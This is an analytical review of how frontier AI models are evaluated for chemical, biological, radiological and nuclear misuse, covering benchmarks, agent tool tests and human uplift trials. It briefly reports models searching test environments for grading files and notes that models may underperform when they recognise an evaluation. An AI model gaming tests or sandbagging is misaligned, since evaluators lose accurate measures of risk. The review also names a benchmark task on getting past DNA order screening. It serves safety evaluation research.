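The combined measure makes more sense, since an accurate answer with most of the steps missing won't help anyone much. But some of the pilot's figures need checking. Under a looser rule, 47.6% of answers count as concerning overall, but the breakdown by category gives more than 75% for each of the nine categories, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

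The graders also disagreed, and the team discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. This changed the medians by less than 2%, so it doesn't explain the results. But it did remove some information, since a specialist who alone sees a serious hazard may be right.

### Agents that use biological software

Researchers use specialised software to design proteins and predict how viruses will change, and operating it usually takes training. An AI agent might remove that barrier by running the software for someone who can't. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND assessment of seven frontier models, cites a recent index of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019.

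The RAND team first tested whether agents with web access could choose the right tool. Many of the seven models scored at or near 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and the model had to work out which function the project needed. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored noticeably lower.

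The team then had agents operate two tools, one that predicts how viral proteins might escape immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could often complete the tasks, but most couldn't do so consistently, and success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or trouble working independently rather than gaps in biological knowledge. The team also added increasing amounts of biological detail to the prompts to imitate users with more expertise, which helped with some combinations of model and task but not others. A biologist might therefore struggle to predict which details would help an agent, which weakens the assumption that experts will always get more out of these systems than novices.

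SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests agents on larger computational tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* lists three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could assemble, getting past DNA order screening, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Reflection AI ran the first two, with ten DNA sequences in each.

In the fragment task, a design passes only if a program finds that it meets all four criteria. Three of the 13 open-weight models succeeded on every scored attempt. The screening task was harder, and Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46.2%. SecureBio reported 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards on a task of the same kind, though the two set-ups may have differed. No one made any DNA in these tests, so a design that passed might still fail in a laboratory.

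### What a failure can rule out

Developers use these tests mainly to rule danger out. If an attack requires a skill that a model clearly lacks, the model can't guide a novice who also lacks it through the whole attack. Passing the test proves much less, because the novice would still need every other skill the attack requires, along with equipment and materials.

Anterola and colleagues give the arithmetic behind this. If an attack has k stages, and each p is the probability of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones, then

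P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If the chance of success at one stage is very low, the chance of completing every stage is also very low. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is about 0.7%, and perfect help with the four easy stages would raise it only to 1%.

The argument fails if there is another way through the hard stage. For a stage with two independent routes, a and b, the formula becomes

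p(stage) = 1 − (1 − pₐ)(1 − p_b)

If routes a and b each have a 10% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage is 19%. If a model is useless for route a but raises route b's chance to 50%, the chance of completing the stage rises to 55%. Evaluators who tested only route a would see the model fail and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Even a well-chosen rule-out test becomes less useful as models improve. In a hypothetical example, each of two generations has 100 models, 20 of which would give a novice dangerous help. The example keeps the share of dangerous models the same to isolate the effect of rising scores.

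| Generation and result | Dangerous models | Other models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, pass | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| Older, fail | 1 | 64 | 1.5% |
| Newer, pass | 20 | 76 | 21% |
| Newer, fail | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Before the test, any model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. In the older generation, a fail cuts that chance to 1.5%, and a pass raises it substantially. In the newer generation, nearly every model passes, including most of the harmless ones, which have the tested skill but can't help with some other necessary stage. A pass now raises the chance only from 20% to 21%.

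The general rule is that

Odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (share of dangerous models that pass / share of other models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is 4.75 for the older generation (95% divided by 20%) and about 1.05 for the newer one. When it is close to 1, a pass provides almost no information. Newer models may be more dangerous than older ones, but evaluators couldn't learn that from this test.

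Evaluators would then like to use a test of a later stage that models still fail, but few exist. Anterola and colleagues find that current tests concentrate on planning and laboratory troubleshooting, and none of the indicators they consider is specific to delivery. Meanwhile, developers have become more cautious about claiming to rule out capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated the model as if it did. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and presented that model's biology tests as ruling out the Critical threshold instead.

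### Getting the model's best performance

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the evaluators elicited the model's best performance, which depends partly on the settings they use. Reflection AI set each model to its highest available reasoning effort, allowed about 65,000 tokens (pieces of words) per call, and ran every test three times.

Small technical faults can also lower a model's score. The instructions for the exact-match tests used a dollar sign as a placeholder in the answer format. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the marking program treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this, but an evaluator who didn't notice might have concluded that a capable model lacked knowledge of biology.

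Repeated attempts raise the score further. In the screening task, Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts but 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three for each sequence. The higher score is right for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, but a novice might not be able to, so the average describes a novice better. For a set of troubleshooting questions, OpenAI instead sampled ten answers to each question and marked the consensus, and GPT-4o scored 69%.

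Evaluators also have to decide how to score unfinished attempts. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts at the fragment task, or 82%. Reflection AI excluded two more attempts that ran out of time. If it had counted them as failures, the score would have been 77%.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent system cards report growing awareness of being tested, and that a model that recognises an evaluation may underperform. An agent could also get a high score without having the skill if it found files that revealed how its work would be graded. Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment for such files but found nothing useful.

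### Refusals and contamination

Refusals cause the same problem as poor elicitation. Suppose that 10 of the 20 dangerous models in the older generation in the table above fail because they refuse to answer. Then 10 of the 74 models that fail, or about 14%, would be dangerous. That is roughly nine times the earlier share, so a fail would be less reassuring. Testing a model before the developer adds safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, avoids part of this problem.

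Outside testers can often test only the public version of a model. RAND's team found that the closed models frequently blocked questions about risky biology, either by refusing or through a separate content filter, so their low scores on these questions are weak evidence of low capability. Reflection AI's exact-match results have a similar flaw, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer. This flaw is serious for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

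Excluding refusals from the score only partly solves the problem. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those refusals raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. But each model refuses different questions, so the adjusted scores are based on different sets of questions. If a model tends to refuse the hardest questions, its adjusted score will overstate its ability.

Contamination pushes scores up. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them in training and may score well only because it remembers them. This is a particular concern for WMDP and LAB-Bench, which are both public. Ackerman and colleagues argue that B3 avoids the problem because it has no answer key for a model to learn. The lack of a key protects against memorised answers, but a developer could still train a model on similar prompts, and specialists have to grade every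 new set of answers by hand.

A contaminated test can make a harmless model look dangerous, which hurts the developer but doesn't endanger the public. Refusals during a test could endanger the public, because they can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them, which can happen well below 100%. On the human pathogen test, the best five of the 13 models scored between 60% and 61%. The test has only 100 questions, so the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Running the test three times evens out variation in a model's answers but doesn't reduce this error, because the questions stay the same. The scores therefore don't show which of the five models is best.

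A model can also beat the experts on a test without saturating it. The best scores on the VCT are still well below the maximum, so the test can show whether next year's model is better than this year's. But it lost most of its value for ruling out dangerous capability once models passed the level at which evaluators would start to worry. If a model's score rises from 52% to 70%, its developer learns that it has improved at virology troubleshooting, but not whether it has become dangerous.

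The usual response is to write a harder test. OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test of tacit knowledge, with GPT-5. Anterola and colleagues class it as unsaturated, but as of July 2026 only OpenAI was using it. A private test is harder to contaminate, but other developers can't compare their models on it. When an existing test is updated, scores on the old and new versions aren't strictly comparable.

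Anthropic has tested a more advanced skill, predicting how changes to a biological sequence will affect its function and then designing new sequences. The company treats success as an early, necessary but not sufficient sign of the ability to help with novel weapons, so this is another rule-out test. Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants, so the test can no longer offer much reassurance about this model.

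## Trials with human participants in biology

Once a model outscores most specialists, evaluators need human uplift trials to learn how much it would help a person. In biology trials, the evidence that models help participants is much clearer for problems solved at a computer than for laboratory work.

### How an uplift trial works

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone (the baseline arm). If people could choose their own group, the most capable might pick the model, and researchers would then mistake their ability for an effect of the model. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and researchers can calculate how large those are likely to be. In some other trials, each person works both with and without a model, but someone who learns a useful method from the model may keep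 using it in later tasks without one.

The people who judge the results shouldn't know which participants had a model, since they might mark a plan more generously if they expected it to be good. In the laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site, two couriers collected samples that participants had labelled with code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples together before assessing them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that one pass mark was too strict and that the researchers lowered it after the trial. Because the researchers still didn't know who had used a model, they couldn't have picked a new mark to favour one group. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

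Researchers also fix the main outcome before they see any results. A trial that tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5% level will find one significant effect on average even if the model makes no difference. By publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis in advance, researchers show that they didn't later pick an outcome that happened to be significant. Other findings from the same trial are weaker evidence, though they can suggest what to test next.

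### Written plans

In the first large trials, in 2024, participants produced plans on paper. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varying expertise plan a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them. OpenAI's trial that year included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

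Newer models have done better. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable.

Reflection AI described a trial with complete novices in its November 2026 report on Beam. None had a background in science or engineering, or had studied beyond undergraduate level. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. The trial had no internet-only baseline group, because Reflection AI wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download.

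A specialist marked each plan against 14 requirements, weighted by importance. These marks made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order. The experts who wrote the rubric left out several key requirements so that it couldn't guide an attacker. As a result, even a plan with full marks might not work.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. If the two models were equally helpful, at least two of the three plans that scored above zero would come from the Kimi K3 group half the time, so the trial provides almost no evidence about which model helps more.

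Reflection AI still sees evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. Even if the advantage is real, it could come from Beam refusing more requests. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI doesn't report how often either model refused the trial's participants. Users could remove such an advantage by retraining the model.

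Reflection AI also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no baseline arm, so it can't measure uplift over the internet. But scores can't go below zero, so a model can't have raised the scores of the 17 participants out of 20 who got zero. The one score of 56 is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. With one such result among ten people, the share of similar novices who would do as well with Kimi K3 could be from less than 1% to about 45%.

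### Problems at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Novices attempted problems that can be solved on a computer, drawn from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, World-Class Biology and ABC-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Those with access could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

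Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to the study (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are ratios of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often.

Participants with models scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the human pathogen test. The largest gain was on the DNA fragment task, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On the eighth benchmark, a long virology design task, people without models did slightly better, though not significantly. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so part of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from models finding the right source.

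Experts had taken four of the tests without models, and novices with models beat them on three. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on routine molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, who could spend up to 90 minutes on each of these questions, while the experts had between 15 and 30. An expert with a model and the same time might have scored much higher.

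On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with help from models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the novices' score with models. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because participants couldn't have known beforehand which model would be best. On the human pathogen test, novices did about as well as the average model. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. However, a few participants had found some of its questions online, and the researchers stopped using the test early.

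Most participants with access to models tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when they compared models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who double-checks a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Participants were also overconfident. When those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Mistakes like these could waste days of work in a laboratory, rather than just losing a mark on a written test.

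Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The researchers conclude that the safeguards barely hindered these participants. But many of the questions test skills that legitimate scientists also need, so refusals may rarely have been warranted.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work in biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days, and were allowed two attempts.

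On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. By the end of the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the o1 group and two from the group without it.

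The help that participants received also makes the result harder to interpret. A specialist stepped in when people got stuck, which let the researchers observe more of the procedure but meant that the baseline arm had help beyond the internet. The task was probably too easy as well. If most people can finish without a model, a trial has little room to show uplift.

In an early version of the study, the researchers watched volunteers work while talking to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

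Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. Detailed records can show where a model helps and where it misleads, but a developer can't learn from watching ten people whether the model doubles a novice's chance of success. A larger trial can collect both descriptive and statistical evidence.

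### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the summer of 2025 they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools and messaging apps on their devices.

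Nobody taught the participants any biology. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks used low-risk materials, but together they modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site reports the success rate for each task.

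| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production, with a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The result surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters who had tried to predict it.

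Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759 for this comparison, which is the probability that the group with models would do at least this well if the models made no difference. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Nine people succeeded in total, and if models made no difference, each was about equally likely to be in either group. The chance that at least four of them would be in the group with models is then about 75%.

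### What nine completions can and can't show

By the same reasoning, nine successes are too few to detect anything but a large difference between the groups. At least eight of the nine would have had to come from the group with access to the models for the result to be statistically significant in the models' favour.

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and they wanted 90% power. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

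n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with models. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 1.282 corresponds to 90% power. With the expected rates, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 the researchers planned.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 58.5% of people without models would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did. The actual baseline completion rate was 6.6%, so a model that doubled the odds of completion would raise the rate to about 12%. Detecting that reliably would have required about 440 people in each group. With its actual sample, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, and it would have missed a tripling, to about 17%, more than a quarter of the time.

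The trial gives a more precise estimate of how often people succeed than of how much models change that rate. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so their completion rate probably lies between about 2% and 13%, far below the 40% that the researchers had planned for. The best estimate of the ratio between the completion rates with and without models is 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

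Hong and colleagues later analysed all five tasks together, which gave them well over 200 successes instead of nine. They estimate that access to models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) Under the assumptions of this analysis, there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all. But the researchers chose the method after the trial, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a planned result would be.

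The estimate of 1.4 also applies to a single hypothetical typical task. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis directly estimates an effect of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.4 across the three tasks would give a much higher figure, nearly 3.

People with models also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so a group that leads early tends to stay ahead.

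Cell culture provides the best evidence that models helped. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and at a higher rate, though the difference in rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a wider and statistically significant gap. But some people dropped out after random assignment, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the higher chance of a false positive.

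The six-point gap in virus production is harder to interpret because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt it. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, roughly 26% with models and 22% without produced the virus. Much of the gap therefore reflects how many people in each group got far enough to try.

### Why results differ between the screen and the laboratory

Part of the apparent gap between the two studies' results comes from the measures they use. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points in the screen study, and success at cell culture rose by 13.5 points in the laboratory. The ratios are about 3.5 and 1.25, because far fewer people could answer the screen questions without help. The odds ratios are 4.16 and about 1.8, so a real difference remains even for the laboratory task on which models helped most. The laboratory trial's main outcome was also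 much more demanding, since it required success at three tasks, while participants in the screen study got credit for each question.

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the remaining difference. A written answer can describe how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile, but people may need to see the cells or watch the technique. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

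But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on practised hands and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, though more than half of the people without models also managed it. The models did worse on cloning, even though much of the difficulty lay in analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, which people can do on paper. The models often got these steps wrong. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

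So at least part of the problem in 2025 was bad written advice, which developers can fix more easily than a lack of hands-on skill. Results that Reflection AI reported on a related skill, designing DNA fragments, suggest that newer models may already give better written advice.

Participants may also have lacked skill in using the models. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But some participants in the screen study had experience in testing models or writing prompts. Benchmark questions don't test skill in using models, because experts write them in precise technical language.

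People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate is also imprecise enough that heavier use could have been linked to more than double the odds of success.

The trial's length may have hidden some of the models' benefit. Participants with models were further along at most steps when the trial ended, and some might have finished with another month. RNA measurement became available only in session 23 of 39. But extra time would also have helped participants without models, so the gap could have grown or closed.

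Participants' motivation could affect the results in either direction. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they couldn't work on the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker might keep going for months, or might give up after the first failure. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a study of a highly dedicated attacker, with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, should have at least 100 people in the group with access to a model. They reason that such a person would keep trying even if the model rarely led to success, so the trial must be large enough to detect rare successes.

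The work in the Active Site trial was easier than a real project would be. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning work. A novice who passed all three tasks would still be far from being able to produce a weapon.

### The cost and timing of laboratory trials

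A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The researcher puts the cost of the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, and therefore sees a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, as the main obstacle.

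The cost comparison is less favourable for a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million at that rate. The actual cost would be lower because most costs are fixed, but researchers would still have to find laboratory space for nearly six times as many people. It might be cheaper to choose tasks that more novices can complete, since researchers learn little from a trial in which almost everyone fails.

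Timing is a harder problem. A company usually plans to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing training, but the participants' part of the trial alone took eight weeks. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using the results to check whether benchmarks are a good guide. Between trials, developers would continue to use benchmarks for each new model.

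This arrangement depends on being able to correct a mistake, and the researcher accepts that it doesn't work for irreversible releases. For an open-weight model such as Beam, a laboratory trial would have to come before release to affect the decision.

The Active Site trial also tested only whether a model could help novices do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert teams working on novel designs to begin now, because such studies will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. The researcher also warns that even a good trial may underestimate a model, since people can take months to learn how to use it well and other companies may build tools that make it more useful.

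There appear to be no published results from laboratory trials with models from 2026. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but that the trials are at an early stage. The best laboratory evidence still comes from trials with models released in mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their own results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

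## Chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations

Public evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse comes mainly from question sets, expert red teaming and written plans. The laboratory trials in biology used harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones, but evaluators can't easily make a similar substitution for an attack that depends on guarded nuclear material.

### What stops an attacker in each domain

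In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI pointed out that export rules and licences often make the equipment and materials for a weapon hard to get. The difficulty varies with the kind of weapon.

Nuclear weapons have the highest physical barriers. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* explained in February 2025 that governments tightly control fissile material and the plants that produce it, and that these plants are expensive and hard to conceal. States also keep much of the necessary expertise secret. An attacker building a radiological weapon can skip the hardest engineering but still has to obtain radioactive material without being noticed. OpenAI considered chemical and biological weapons the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. Biological weapons can cause harm on a larger scale than chemical ones, because a contagious organism can spread far beyond those first exposed,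 while the harm from a chemical depends on how much of it reaches people.

Gupta and colleagues compiled figures on past cases from two databases. The table covers plots in which non-state actors apparently intended to release an agent.

| Domain | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots | 214 ended in use of the agent (55%), 11 of them with at least 100 casualties |
| Biological | 89 plots | 23 ended in use of the agent (26%), none with 100 casualties |
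| Radiological | 42 plots | 3 ended in use of the agent (7%), none with 100 casualties |
| Nuclear | 23 thefts or transfers of high-threat material | 19 ended with the recovery of the material |

Chemical attacks are the most common in these records and the only ones that caused a hundred casualties. But the records contain nothing close to a pandemic, which is the main fear about biological misuse.

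These differences affect what evaluators need to test. In chemistry and biology, they mostly want to know whether a model can replace practical skill. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI also worries that a model could help someone gain access to a nuclear threat without being detected, which is hard to simulate in a laboratory.

### Chemical evaluations

Developers usually put chemical and biological weapons in one category and test mainly the biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses biology tests as the indicators for the whole category. The section on chemical and biological threats in its GPT-4.5 system card has six tests, all about biology. OpenAI also ran the chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark but didn't publish the score in the card.

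This shortcut is cautious in one respect, because OpenAI promises both biological and chemical safeguards for a model that crosses the threshold on biology. But a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in biology could stay below the threshold. That risk is probably small, since general-purpose models tend to improve in both subjects together, but OpenAI would need chemistry tests to confirm it.

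Anthropic's practice looks similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its weapons evaluations as covering chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already treats several models as past its lower threshold, for help with known weapons, so it now focuses on the higher one, for novel weapons. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for the higher threshold was to design RNA sequences. Success on this biology task is weak evidence of ability to do expert work in chemistry. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to develop new evaluations with third parties and run more tests with people.

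The UK AI Security Institute has published results from its open-ended chemistry questions, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports strong capabilities in chemistry, but neither result measures uplift.

### Nuclear and radiological question sets

OpenAI has described two sets of multiple-choice questions on nuclear and radiological topics, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other has 87 questions on nuclear and radiological threats that require expert or tacit knowledge, connecting different fields, or calculation.

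In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI's research agent, deep research, scored highest on both sets, with 77% on the larger and 74% on the smaller. The card gives no human baseline for either set, though it gives one for four of the six biology tests. The smaller set has so few questions that the score has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

Using only unclassified information, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It acknowledged that the lack of classified information limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. The best scores on the question sets were above 70%, so the results are weak evidence that models can't help, and the case for safety has to rest mostly on the physical barriers.

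For its earlier o1 model, OpenAI also ran a structured campaign in which specialists held long, free-form conversations with the models to test whether the models could help with steps in weapons development.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 on CBRN risk as a whole, but in April 2025 it made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "Research Category", which it studies without setting the High and Critical thresholds it uses for biology. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear and radiological risks fail.

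OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* partly explains this by citing the physical barriers and legal controls, and states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework has three CBRN tiers, but the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. xAI doesn't evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities at all, citing the existing nonproliferation regimes.

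### Testing behind classification

The US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has classified knowledge that developers lack. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the NNSA had been red teaming Anthropic's models since April 2024, beginning with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported at the time that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any findings because of the nature of the work.

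After a year of red teaming, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with NNSA, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

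The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been worrying, because misses on 5.2% of them account for the whole 3.8% error rate. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter in use, because real traffic is almost entirely harmless. Among 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would flag about 500 harmless conversations and nine dangerous ones. In use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

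All these scores measure the classifier, which is a safeguard. Anthropic doesn't report how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons, which questions NNSA's specialists asked or what they would have considered a dangerous answer. It has good reason not to, since a list of the questions a model answered correctly could itself help someone build a weapon. But without these details, outsiders can't compare the result with those of other models, check whether the red team tried hard enough or see whether the danger is growing.

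Secrecy also limits what developers know about their own models. An employee without a security clearance may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct or merely plausible. If the government reports only that a model passed, the developer doesn't learn how close it came to failing.

### Amazon's study of all four domains

Amazon's study, published in July 2026, is unusual in using one procedure for all four domains. Gupta and colleagues turned the language of safety frameworks into criteria for who takes part, what they plan and how much improvement counts as material uplift. They then applied the criteria to an unnamed frontier model before its release.

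The researchers wanted people who knew enough to act on a model's advice but weren't specialists. Chemistry participants, like those in biology, needed at least one college course in the subject but couldn't have a degree in it. Radiological participants needed a course that covered radiation. Nuclear participants could have taken no more than two courses in nuclear science, and there was no minimum because ordinary courses teach little about weapons. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered.

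Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people, arguing that including them would have inflated the measured effect. It shouldn't have, because a comparison group of equally skilled people would have had the same advantage. Their better reason is that, under most safety frameworks, the question is whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. Because of the exclusion, the results don't apply to experts.

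Each scenario fixed the attacker's profile, target, weapon and budget so graders could compare plans within a domain. Participants planned the remaining stages, from acquiring resources to protecting themselves and getting past defences. The nuclear scenario covered acquiring material and moving it across a border but not building a weapon, which is the part governments classify most heavily.

The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups, most of them with about 45 people.

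| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised the plan with the model |
| B | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part |
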